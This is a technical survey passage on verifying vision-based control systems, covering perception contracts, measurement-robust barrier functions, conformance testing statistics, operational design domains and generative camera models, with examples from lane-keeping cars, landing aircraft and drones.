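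The proof depends on two simplifications. First, the model has to exclude the case where someone steps out when the car is 8 m away at full speed, because the state would then leave R whatever the network outputs. Badithela and colleagues exclude it by using a static scene. Second, the calculation assumes that the brakes respond at once. At 10 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the stopping distance.

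This contract permits phantom pedestrians everywhere, since they can only slow the car down, by 0.5 m/s per phantom frame. To rule out needless stops as well, an engineer could forbid phantoms whenever the speed is 0.5 m/s or less, because one more would stop the car. Phantoms at higher speeds might still slow the car to a crawl at an empty crosswalk.

*Pacti* (2023) derives a probabilistic contract for an object detector near a crosswalk. The contract for the whole system sets minimum probabilities of correct behaviour that depend on the distance to the crosswalk. *Pacti* "divides" this contract by the controller's contract, and the quotient is a set of bounds on how often the detector must recognise each class. These bounds apply to average rates, so they allow an occasional miss at 9 m, which the contract above forbids.

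### From invariants to temporal formulas

Replacing the real perception with M gives an abstract system in which the percept can be anything the contract allows:

x(t+1) ∈ { f(x(t), g(z)) : z ∈ M(x(t)) }

If M covers the real perception in every state this system can reach, each step of the real system is also a possible step of the abstract one, so every real execution is also an abstract execution. Hsieh and colleagues proved this and concluded that invariants of the abstract system also hold for the real one.

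The same argument extends from invariants to LTL formulas over true propositions, because whether an execution satisfies such a formula depends only on its sequence of states. If every abstract execution satisfies the formula, so does every real one. The guarantee applies to the true trace, even though the controller received only percepts.

The inference works in one direction only, because the abstract system usually has executions that the real one lacks, and these can violate a formula that the real system satisfies. "Eventually" properties are affected most. The first crosswalk contract permits the label "pedestrian" in every frame, so the abstract car can stop at an empty crosswalk and wait forever, which violates F *past*. Proving F *past* would require a condition such as "no more than ten phantom frames in a row". A map from states to percepts can express this condition only if the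 state includes a counter.

This may be one reason published work mostly verifies invariants. But Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) also verify stability and convergence in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that must shrink as the system moves, whichever percept in M it receives. A contract that made |x| shrink at every step would rule out the network that always outputs 0. They applied the method to a vision-based landing system, using data from simulations and Google Earth.

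A controller built from a temporal formula usually contains a task automaton, which records how much of the task is complete and advances on the perceived labels. The car's next action then depends on the automaton's state q as well as the car's position and speed, so the system state has to include q. Otherwise the proof would not account for errors that persist. For example, a single missed detection can make the automaton permanently mark "wait until the crosswalk is clear" as satisfied.

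The invariant must therefore range over pairs (x, q). To compare the controller's automaton state with what happened, the analyst can add a second copy of the automaton that advances on the true labels, and require that the controller's copy never get ahead of it. Astorga and colleagues already include the controller's state in their invariants, but their contracts refer only to the quantities that the network estimates. Any percept they permit must therefore be harmless in every controller state that the invariant allows.

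### What distinguishes a contract from other conditions on a network

Local robustness compares a network's outputs with one another, whereas a contract compares an output with the true state. In the example of the point on a line, a network that outputs 3 for every image is perfectly robust, but it violates the contract at the centre, where the largest permitted percept is 2. Conversely, a network whose estimate jumps when a few pixels change can still satisfy the contract, as long as both values lie in M(x).

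Engineers also write contracts for ordinary components. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) describes these as pairs of assumptions about a component's surroundings and guarantees about its behaviour, much like a data sheet. M refers to the true state, whereas a contract that related a network's inputs to its outputs would be a condition on pixels and labels. Astorga and colleagues compare the true state to a ghost variable, which in program verification is a quantity that appears in the specification but not in the running program.

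A car on the road cannot check whether its percept lies in M(x), because it has no access to the true state x. Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract, which gives the states compatible with a percept.

A uniform error bound, |z − z*| ≤ r for the true value z*, is the special case in which M(x) is always centred on z* and has the same radius r. Mitra and colleagues note that it works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. A general contract can allow large errors where they are harmless and only small ones where they are dangerous. It can also allow larger errors in one direction where only the other is dangerous.

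### Starting from the error bound

So far, the controller has been fixed, and the goal has been to find which perception errors it tolerates. Control theorists often start instead with a bound on the perception error and design a controller that tolerates it.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, study a system with known linear dynamics that estimates its position from images. They assume that, within some radius r of a training point, the estimation error grows by at most S per unit of distance from that point. If the error is at most R₀ at the training points, then it is at most R₀ + S·D at distance D within that radius.

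The controller limits the distance in turn. Let D₀ be how far the system would stray from the training data with perfect measurements, and let Φ be the largest deviation that a measurement error of size 1 can cause. Then D is at most D₀ + Φ times the error. Substituting this into the first bound gives:

error ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀) / (1 − S·Φ), if S·Φ < 1

If R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.5, D₀ = 0.2 m and Φ = 1, the error is at most 0.4 m and the system stays within 0.6 m of the training data, so r has to be at least 0.6 m. If Φ were 2, each error could cause a deviation large enough to cause an equally large error, and the bound would disappear. Dean, Matni and colleagues therefore make a limit on Φ part of the controller design. They also construct examples in which exceeding the limit makes the system unstable, so the limit is not always stricter than necessary.

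In the driving simulator CARLA, their robust controllers kept a simplified vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed, which made control fail too. The weak point is S, which they estimate from the steepest change seen in samples. The margin needed to make this estimate safe depends on smoothness constants that are also unknown. The basic model also treats the image as a function of the state alone, which leaves out the weather, although they say many results extend to disturbances with a bounded effect on the perception estimate.

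*VISION-SLS* (2026) takes the same approach with learned visual representations. It notes that methods with guarantees are still mostly limited to linear, low-dimensional systems, or they separate estimation from control. This separation prevents a robot from moving to see better.

#### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A popular tool for nonlinear systems is the control barrier function, a function b of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller may let b fall, but only at a limited rate that reaches zero at the boundary: db/dt ≥ −α(b), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A safety filter replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that meets this condition.

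With a camera, the filter can evaluate the condition only at the estimated state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the action u has to satisfy, at the estimated state,

db/dt + α(b) ≥ ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖)

The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how fast the left side can change with the state. Between the estimate and the true state, the left side changes by at most the right side, so it is still at least zero at the true state, and the system stays safe. The term in ‖u‖ makes the condition stricter for strong actions, because their effect is harder to predict from an inexact state.

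The same paper also solves the condition for the largest tolerable error at each true state. This bound is large where the controller strongly influences b, or where the system would stay safe without the controller's help. It is in effect a perception contract with a radius that varies by state, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues use it to decide where a network needs more training data.

They tested the filter on a simulated balancing Segway. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter did not. The result was the same with estimates learned from 800 camera images. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the filter assumed, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run. When no action meets the condition, implementations often let the filter violate it slightly, at a penalty,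 which also loses the strict guarantee.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) both note that the method needs an error bound in advance, and *ATOM-CBF* extends the method to images unlike the training data. Rober, Jia and How (2026) write in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that existing robust filters can still fail or become too cautious as errors grow. Their filter guided a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, through obstacles despite position errors that caused collisions when the robot used a standard filter. It replaces a worst-case calculation with a learned term, but their theoretical analysis covers the version with the calculation.

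#### Reinforcement learning from images

A system that learns by trial and error can do damage while it learns. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents VSRL, a method that tests every action before the system takes it. An object detector extracts the relevant objects' positions from the image, and a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof checks whether the action is safe at those positions. If it isn't, VSRL picks a safe action at random.

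In four simple simulated tasks, VSRL took no unsafe actions during training, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm, took between 3,733 and 13,983. VSRL's final rewards were similar to PPO's, except in a car-following task, where they were much higher (967 against 529).

The guarantee assumes that every detected position is within ε of the true one. This uniform contract also rules out missed objects. The theorem proves only that the perceived positions always satisfy the safety condition. To guarantee safety for the true positions, the condition has to include a margin. In one of the paper's examples, the controller keeps the perceived gap to an obstacle above ε, so the true gap stays positive if each of the two positions is off by at most ε/2.

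One of the assumptions that Hunt and colleagues call mild is stronger than it looks, because the model of motion has to predict how the *perceived* positions change. A jitter of a few centimetres in a parked car's detected position is enough to violate a model in which parked cars stand still.

### Does the proof only move the difficulty?

A sceptic could accept all these proofs and still object that they leave out the hard part. Proving correctness took only a few lines of algebra in both examples above, but it is still just as uncertain whether a detector recognises every pedestrian within 11 m in every kind of light in E. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shifts the problem to showing that M covers the network. In the published version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, they expect fully formal verification of perception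 to remain challenging for the foreseeable future.

The sceptic is right about proof, but conformance can at least be tested. The claim that "the network recognises pedestrians" cannot be tested until someone decides which mistakes count. To test conformance, a tester takes an image whose true state x is known, runs the network on it, and checks whether the percept lies in M(x). The tester doesn't need to drive the car or model its brakes.

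Astorga and colleagues add that a passed check can show more than a safe test drive. Their contracts have to hold for every value of the quantities that the network doesn't estimate, such as the car's speed or the wetness of the road. If an image from a slow drive on a dry road passes the check, the same percept would also have been harmless on a fast, wet drive, whereas the drive itself shows only that nothing went wrong in the dry. Testers can also use the contract to search for images whose percept falls outside M(x).

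Li, Yang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to work out how many images a test needs. Suppose the tester fixes the contract first, then draws n independent test cases, and finds that a fraction p̂ conforms. With confidence 1 − δ, the true conformance rate p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At 99 percent confidence, n is about 23,000 for a gap of one percentage point and 2.3 million for a gap of a tenth of a point.

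The rate p is an average over the states and environments the tester sampled, but the induction requires conformance in every state of R. A network with p = 99 percent might fail on one image in a hundred everywhere, or on every image of a person in a dark coat 9 m ahead. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn against reading such a rate as the probability that the system is safe, unless one knows how the sampled conditions relate to operating conditions.

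## Building contracts from data and finding the conditions in which they hold

Simple braking arithmetic was enough to derive the pedestrian contract. A contract for a steering controller takes more work because the controller contains trigonometric functions and a limit on the steering angle. A useful contract must also allow for the errors a particular network tends to make. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has written several programs that build contracts from labelled images. The earlier programs look for a contract that would make the system correct and then measure how often the network satisfies it, while the later ones base the contract on the network's behaviour and then check whether the system tolerates that behaviour.

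### The largest safe ball in each cell

Hsieh and colleagues let the data determine the centre of each allowed set and the safety requirement determine its size. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the states into a grid of cells.
2. In each cell, render images at random states and in random environments, run the network on them, and record each percept next to the true value z*.
3. Fit a linear function Az* + b to these pairs by regression. This function gives the network's typical output in the cell, including any bias.
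4. Find the shortest distance from this typical output to a percept that would make the controller break the invariant. A ball with a slightly smaller radius contains only safe percepts.
5. Combine the balls into a map M, put M in place of the network in the controller's C code, and check the whole program with CBMC, a program verifier.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem. For each cell, the solver computes

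r* = min ‖z − (Az*(x) + b)‖, over all x in the cell and all z with f(x, g(z)) outside R

The solver also returns a bound on how far its answer could be above the true minimum. Hsieh and colleagues subtract this bound from the answer, so numerical error can only make the ball too small. If no percept can break the invariant, the radius is infinite.

Step 5 is there because code can differ from the formulas it implements. For example, the steering law contains arctan(Kd/v), where d is the distance from the lane centre, v is the speed and K is a constant. A C program has to compute this with a different function to avoid dividing by zero.

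The construction guarantees correctness, but it doesn't guarantee that the network conforms to the contract. Hsieh and colleagues measure conformance afterwards on new images, using what they call precision, the share of percepts that fall inside the ball.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. The states ranged up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and up to 15° from the lane's direction, and the grids had 40, 80 or 160 cells. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, with at least 300 images per cell. Each contract took between 5 and 23 minutes to compute.

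In the finest grid, several cells had precision above 90 percent. Small cells help because a straight line fits the network's output better over a short range. They also isolate the worst states, which would otherwise limit the radius for a whole large cell. Precision rose further when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because the percepts varied less.

Finer grids can require many cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the percept. Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states into four quadrants and eight rings around the lane-keeping target. The number of rings doesn't depend on the number of quantities, and the results showed the same pattern of good and bad cells.

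### Why the contract fails in some cells

In other cells the precision was close to zero. The car's invariant required that some measure of tracking error never grow from one step to the next. Hsieh and colleagues tried several measures, and the set of failing cells changed each time. In the table, ψ is the angle between the car and the lane.

| Requirement | Where precision is near zero |
|---|---|
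| \|ψ + arctan(Kd/v)\| never grows | a diagonal band through the centre of the grid |
| \|d\| never grows | a band along d = 0 |
| the length of the vector (d, ψ) never grows | a spot around the centre, and two corners |
| the length of (d, ψ) stays at or below 1.27 | two corners only |

The error measure in the first row is the size of the steering angle the controller would choose. It is zero whenever the car is off-centre but already pointing back at the angle the controller wants. As with the point on a line, requiring that the error never grows allows no misperception where the error is already zero, which here means throughout this band of states. Hsieh and colleagues compare this to a control system with limited resolution, which can approach its target but never settle exactly on it.

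Hsieh and colleagues add that the failure matters little because the car is centred and straight in these states. That is true of the spot in the third row, but the diagonal band extends to states where the car is more than a metre from the lane centre, although heading back towards it. For the band, they say that the invariant is too weak to prove in one step and suggest looking for a stronger one.

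Replacing "never grows" with a fixed limit removed the failures around the centre but not those in the corners, where the car is far to one side and pointing away from the centre. The corner failures are real. Astorga and colleagues, who worked with the same car and network, report that perception often fails in such states and that the controller then steers the car off the road. Low precision can therefore mean either that the requirement is needlessly strict or that the network is dangerous, and one has to look at the state to tell which.

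The second test system was CropFollow, a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops 76 cm apart. It uses a different network from the car and moves differently, and the simulated fields held corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The diagonal band and the bad corners appeared again. The robot uses a variant of the car's steering law and the same error measure, so these probably explain the band more than either network does.

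Hsieh and colleagues also ran the car with the coarsest contract in place of LaneNet, feeding the controller a random percept from M(x) at each step. Over 50 runs of three seconds, the average tracking error was close to the error with LaneNet. This suggests that M is a good surrogate for the network, but it doesn't show that M is an abstraction, which would have to cover the network's rare outputs too.

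### Learning the contract as a formula

A ball is often the wrong shape when the tolerance differs by direction. Astorga and colleagues instead write the contract as a logical formula and learn it by trial and correction:

1. Take pairs of true value and percept from labelled images. Mark a pair as harmless if the controller, acting on that percept, preserves the invariant from every state with that true value.
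2. Build a decision tree that separates harmless from harmful pairs without a single mistake.
3. Have a solver search for a pair that the tree accepts but that can break the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the data as a harmful pair and build a new tree. Otherwise, the tree is the contract.

One of the resulting contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane centre and points back towards it at an angle of 6° to 9°. An error is positive if it makes the car steer further left, away from the centre. If the distance error in metres and the angle error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the contract only requires the angle error to be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6°). It allows sums up to 0.415 under an extra condition on the car's position and perceived angle. Negative errors have no limit, since they only make the car turn more sharply towards the centre. Astorga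 and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract by looking at the network's errors.

The lane-keeping car experiment used 24,144 images, divided the states into 40 regions, and relaxed the invariant near the lane centre. In 30 of the regions, every training image was harmless. When the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the program found a contract for each of the 40 regions, taking up to 141 rounds per region. It also found contracts for all 25 regions of the farm robot. These results are for trees that could use the true and perceived values separately. Trees that could use only the differences between those values failed in 7 of the robot's regions.

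A contract for one of the ten remaining regions of the car can include only the harmless images. The network violates such a contract, because the training data already contain violations. The contract is still useful to an engineer because it shows which errors the network has to stop making.

Astorga and colleagues compared their formulas with the balls of Hsieh and colleagues at a fixed speed. Computing the balls took about 5 seconds per region, while finding the formulas took over 90. The balls covered an average of 95 percent of the harmless percepts in regions without harmful training images, but only 51 percent in the other regions. The formulas covered practically all the harmless percepts, but the program found formulas for only 33 or 38 of the 40 regions, depending on the kind of tree.

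New data then came from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts sorted 99.9 percent of the new pairs correctly in the safe regions and 80 to 89 percent in the others. In one image, LaneNet misidentified a three-lane road as a two-lane road, so a car in the rightmost lane kept its heading when it should have steered right. The error was harmless at low speed but would have broken the invariant at higher speed, and the contract rejected the percept.

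The proof of correctness has a gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes reports a counterexample that the tree already excludes. A second solver, Z3, filters out these false alarms. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when only false alarms were left, but they acknowledge that they have not technically proved such contracts safe.

### Shrinking the environment until the proof succeeds

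If a network makes harmful errors, no contract can be both correct and conformant. An engineer can retrain the network, change the controller, or restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Engineers call these conditions (the light, weather, road type and so on) the operational design domain. Li, Yang and colleagues present an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for such a domain and a contract at the same time. It starts from a wide range E of environments and repeats these steps:

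1. Sample states and environments, and fit the centre of M(x) to the network's percepts by regression. Then fit a radius that varies with the state, such that a chosen share of the percepts, say 91 percent, lies inside M(x).
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach at each time when M replaces the network.
3. If these states always meet the requirement, stop and return M and E.
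4. If at some time all of them violate the requirement, stop and return the starting states and E as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting states in two, and remove from E the conditions in which the percepts are farthest from the truth. Always keep one "nominal" environment in which the system is known to work.

When the set of environmental conditions E shrinks, the percepts for a given state usually vary less. The sets M(x) of percepts that the contract allows in each state x then shrink too, and so does the range of states the system can reach. Once all of those states satisfy the requirement, the contract M is correct, and the network conforms to it to the chosen degree on average across E. The remaining E is the operational design domain.

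Li, Yang and colleagues tested DaRePC on two simulated aircraft. The first is a plane that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation computes the plane's position and orientation from them. The plane must stay within a series of shrinking boxes as it descends or abort the landing. The second is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates.

| | Landing plane | Racing drone |
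|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | fog, ambient light |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Unsafe runs inside the domain | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside the domain | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The plane's domain has an irregular shape that an engineer would have been unlikely to guess. On a scale where normal ambient light is 1.0, DaRePC removed many of the conditions below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed a patch where the ambient light was almost normal, between 0.95 and 1.1, but the sun was at an angle of 14° to 23° and its glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. The system worked with the sun at the same angle and ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim light. A domain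 defined by one range for ambient light and a separate range for the sun's angle would have to include the patch with glare or exclude many good conditions.

DaRePC removes conditions in which it cannot prove safety, some of which may be safe. Two of the ten landings outside the domain succeeded. For a larger set of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed. DaRePC never removes the nominal environment, so the light alone cannot explain these failures.

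Li, Yang and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, DaRePC always stops with a contract or a counterexample. The system has to meet or violate the requirement with some margin, and the contract has to converge to the network's actual output as E shrinks to the nominal environment. They checked the second assumption on 80,000 samples and found that the sets M(x) shrank and stayed nested. The theorem doesn't guarantee how large the final E will be, so a domain that contained little besides the nominal environment would satisfy it.

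The theorem also assumes full conformance, but the algorithm's target is 90 or 70 percent. In the 30 landings inside the domain, 29,590 of about 30,000 percepts lay within the contract, which leaves an average of 14 violations per landing. The safety proof therefore did not apply to a typical landing, although every landing was safe. One landing left the reachable set computed in the proof. The other 29 stayed inside it, presumably because most violations were small or the controller corrected them within a few steps.

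Mitra's team proved that lane tracking in cars and landing systems for autonomous aircraft are safe if perception conforms to its contract, and the team's measurements show that it conforms most of the time. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* described the result more broadly, as a proof that these systems are safe, and reported that Boeing planned to test the strategy on an experimental aircraft that year.

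The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones, so the same state and environment can produce different percepts depending on how the drone got there. A contract that maps states to percepts doesn't represent this history. Li, Yang and colleagues addressed this problem by sampling along the planned flight path, which makes the test data resemble the flights but also makes the contract specific to that path.

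### Proving that the plane returns to its path

The landing proof in DaRePC covers planes that start from a small box in the air. With their Lyapunov perception contracts, Li, Ji and colleagues prove that the plane converges to within 3.6 m of its planned path. Their Lyapunov function V combines the plane's position error and its orientation error. Correctness requires that, outside the target region,

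dV/dt < 0 for every percept in M(x)

To check that V decreases outside the target region, the algorithm divides the states into small cells and uses a tool called CROWN to compute an upper bound on dV/dt in each. If the bound is zero or more in any cell outside the target region, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments, fits a new contract and tries again. This check doesn't require computing reachable states, so error from overestimating them cannot build up over a long landing.

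The function V has to be supplied by hand, and Li, Ji and colleagues use one that works for the same controller with perfect perception. A poor choice of V can fail the check even if the system converges, making the algorithm shrink the domain more than necessary. The check covers only the states in the grid, so the plane has to start where a decreasing V keeps it inside the grid. In this version, the network estimates only the plane's position, and gyroscopes measure its orientation.

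Li, Ji and colleagues varied the light and the sun in the rendered images, as in the earlier landing study. They also used Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with dimmer light and different amounts of snow. The algorithm found a contract and a domain for both sets of images. The Google Earth images look more like real runways, but a person still had to decide in advance which conditions to vary.

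Every domain found this way accounts only for the conditions used to describe it. A domain described by light and sun angle does not account for a dirty lens or a wet runway. To use that domain, the plane or its operator must also be able to measure the light and the sun's angle well enough to know when the plane is outside it.

### How much a conformance test can establish

If a tester runs a network on 300 independent images and every percept conforms to the contract, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true violation rate is below about 1 percent. With a violation rate of v, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − v)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when v is about 1 percent.

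If a test of 459 images turns up no violations, the violation rate is at most 1 percent, with 99 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of only 7 percent from the same test, because it ignores the fact that a rate close to zero varies little from sample to sample. Reaching 1 percent with the inequality would take about 23,000 images. But the tighter bound is available only when the test turns up no violations. Hsieh and colleagues had cells with many violations, so they used the inequality. With 300 images, the true precision of a cell is at least the measured precision minus 6.2 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence.

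This confidence applies to one cell at a time. If all 160 cells of the finest grid had a violation rate of 1 percent, about eight of them would still pass a 300-image test without a violation. If no cell showed a violation, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence only that all 160 rates are below 2.7 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the contract was fixed before the test. Hsieh and colleagues meet this assumption by using separate test images. DaRePC chooses the radius so that 91 percent of its samples conform and then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same samples, which is, strictly speaking, invalid. The error is probably small, because there are 40,000 samples and the formula for the radius is simple, but testing on new images would remove the doubt.

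The 300 images must also be independent. Images rendered at random states meet this condition, but 300 consecutive frames from a ten-second drive are closer to a single observation.

Even a valid bound of 1 percent applies only to a single step. The lane-keeping model takes ten steps a second, so a 1 percent violation rate would mean one violation every ten seconds on average. This is one reason Hsieh and colleagues warn that precision is not a probability of system safety. Precision can also understate safety, because a percept outside the contract often does no harm, as the landings showed.

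The other reason is that the rate depends on how the tester chose the images. Hsieh and colleagues sampled states and environments uniformly, but a real car doesn't encounter dawn and daylight, or every position in its lane, equally often. If no situation is more than k times as common in operation as in the test, the violation rate in operation is at most k times the rate in the test. A bound of 1 percent therefore becomes 10 percent if dawn driving at the edge of the lane is ten times as common in operation as in the test. This reasoning gives no bound if the test left out a situation that occurs in operation.

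In both flight studies, the shift happened to raise conformance, from 92.4 percent on the samples used to build the landing contract to 98.6 percent during landings, and from 72.4 to 93.6 percent for the drone. Li, Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that their guarantees make sense only if the distribution stays the same in deployment, and call for methods to detect when it changes. In 2026, Miao and colleagues still described conformance as something to validate empirically from a network's inputs and outputs.

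## Modelling the camera so that the network itself can be verified

Since nobody has an exact formula for the sensor function s, some researchers replace it with a model G that takes a state x, and usually a few extra variables z for things such as lighting, and produces an image. Feeding that image to the real network h gives a combined function, h(G(x, z)), which has a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Tools that verify neural networks can bound its output over a box of states, and reachability analysis can then compute which states the closed loop may reach.

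The proof carries over to the real system if G can produce every image the camera could deliver:

for every state x and environment e, some z gives G(x, z) = s(x, e)

A model with this property is an abstraction of the camera, and the same argument applies to it as to a perception contract. A model that merely produces similar images is a surrogate. A proof about a surrogate covers only the images it can generate, and the camera may produce others.

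*Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) explains why robustness to small pixel changes, which most network verifiers check, is of little use for verifying a system with a moving camera. A slight change of angle can alter every pixel, so a per-pixel bound wide enough to cover this change would be too loose to prove anything.

### Writing a pinhole camera as a neural network

Runways suit this approach because their geometry is simple and known. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, model a runway as two lines 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. An ideal pinhole camera sees them in black and white, at 16 by 16 pixels. The camera becomes a network of ReLU units, which output max(x, 0), with weights that come from geometry instead of training:

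1. A pinhole camera divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. Each state corresponds to exactly one such description, so a property proved in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.
2. A pixel is on if the runway line crosses one of its four edges. Checking one edge means comparing the signs of four numbers, all of them linear in the new coordinates.
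3. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which takes two ReLU units.

This takes 68 units per pixel for each line, or 34,816 in total. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the result produces the same images as the pinhole camera. But an exact match needs a threshold, because a black-and-white pixel switches abruptly, and ReLU units can only approximate one because their output is continuous.

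They then joined this network to a landing controller and divided the new coordinate space into 4,096 cubes. For sequences of up to 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, a solver searched for the largest amount the controller's output could vary within a cube without breaking the requirement. A network verifier then checked that the controller stayed within this limit. It took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The method can express temporal formulas such as "the aircraft eventually lands", but in the experiment they verified only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region. The camera model also has no image noise.

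In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend the idea to any flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign. They use the camera model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a certified error bound. The bound holds under three conditions: the object is fully in view, poses that produce the same image lie close together, and the real image differs from the modelled one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Under these conditions, the network provably conforms to a uniform perception contract, and a tester can measure whether the noise condition holds. In tests with images of a traffic sign from an event-based camera, the estimates stayed within the bound.

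### Regions of space that give the same image

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, model the surroundings as a computer-graphics scene made of coloured triangles. In their renderer, moving the camera doesn't change the image as long as every triangle corner stays within the same pixel. Space therefore divides into image-invariant regions, and the camera captures the same image from every position in a region, so running the network once on that image gives its output for infinitely many positions. The network can be of any size, because the method treats it as a black box.

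The regions can be tiny, however. For the paper's example camera, with 1,920 pixels across and a focal length of 35 mm, a sideways movement of 4 mm shifts a corner 10 m away by a whole pixel. Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road-following drone. According to Mitra and colleagues, the method handled scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, and the largest took about an hour.

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, uses interval images to avoid listing every region. An interval image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values, wide enough to include every image visible from a given region of space. A network verifier takes these ranges and returns all the directions the network might output, and the algorithm follows each of them.

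The ranges do not record how pixels depend on each other. Suppose the edge between a dark wall and a bright sky lies somewhere in a row of ten pixels. The edge has 11 possible positions, so there are 11 possible images, but the interval image lets each pixel be dark or bright independently, which gives 1,024 combinations even if we ignore greys. The network might steer into the wall only when given one of the impossible images. When the analysis finds a collision, the algorithm therefore traces it back to the part of the starting region it came from, splits that part into smaller pieces and checks again. With this refinement, Habeeb and colleagues could analyse scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

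Both methods assume a camera that always points in the same direction and a vehicle that moves forward at every step. They also fix the scene's colours, so a proof for noon does not cover dusk. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the images from a range of camera poses in Gaussian splat scenes, which represent objects as clouds of soft coloured blobs. People usually fit such scenes to photographs, so they can look more like a real place than scenes built by hand from triangles. The method can also bound the effect of changes in the scene, and it ran 2 to 14 times faster than the existing method for triangle scenes.

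### Training a generator in place of the camera

Skid marks and worn paint are hard to include in a geometric formula, but a network can learn to generate images that contain them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s, guided by a wing-mounted camera. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). In a cGAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs here are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables, which have no fixed meaning and account for differences between images taken in the same state.

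The first generator was too complex for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one to imitate it and joined that to the controller. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error, it stays on the runway. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there.

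These guarantees hold for every image the generator can produce from the permitted latent values. After looking at their first verification results, Katz and colleagues narrowed the latent range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because values near the ends often produced unrealistic artefacts. The change was reasonable and hardly affected their measure of how well the generator covers the training images, but it also made the property easier to prove because it had to hold for fewer images.

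#### Where over-approximation comes from

The cell method allows many movements that the joined system cannot make. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, trace these to two causes. Within a step, the method computes separate ranges for position and steering, which loses the connection between them. An aircraft to the right of the centreline steers left, but the ranges may also allow it to steer right. Between steps, the method rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells, and these errors build up.

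Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by analysing the generator, controller and dynamics together, and the second by unrolling several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. In the taxiing example, the final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

Their second example is an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one control step at a time, they could not prove a single cell safe, even for a car that was barely moving and almost 60 m away, because of rounding. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but the analysis rounds this up to the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. Over many steps, the rounding adds up until the car reaches the obstacle in the analysis.

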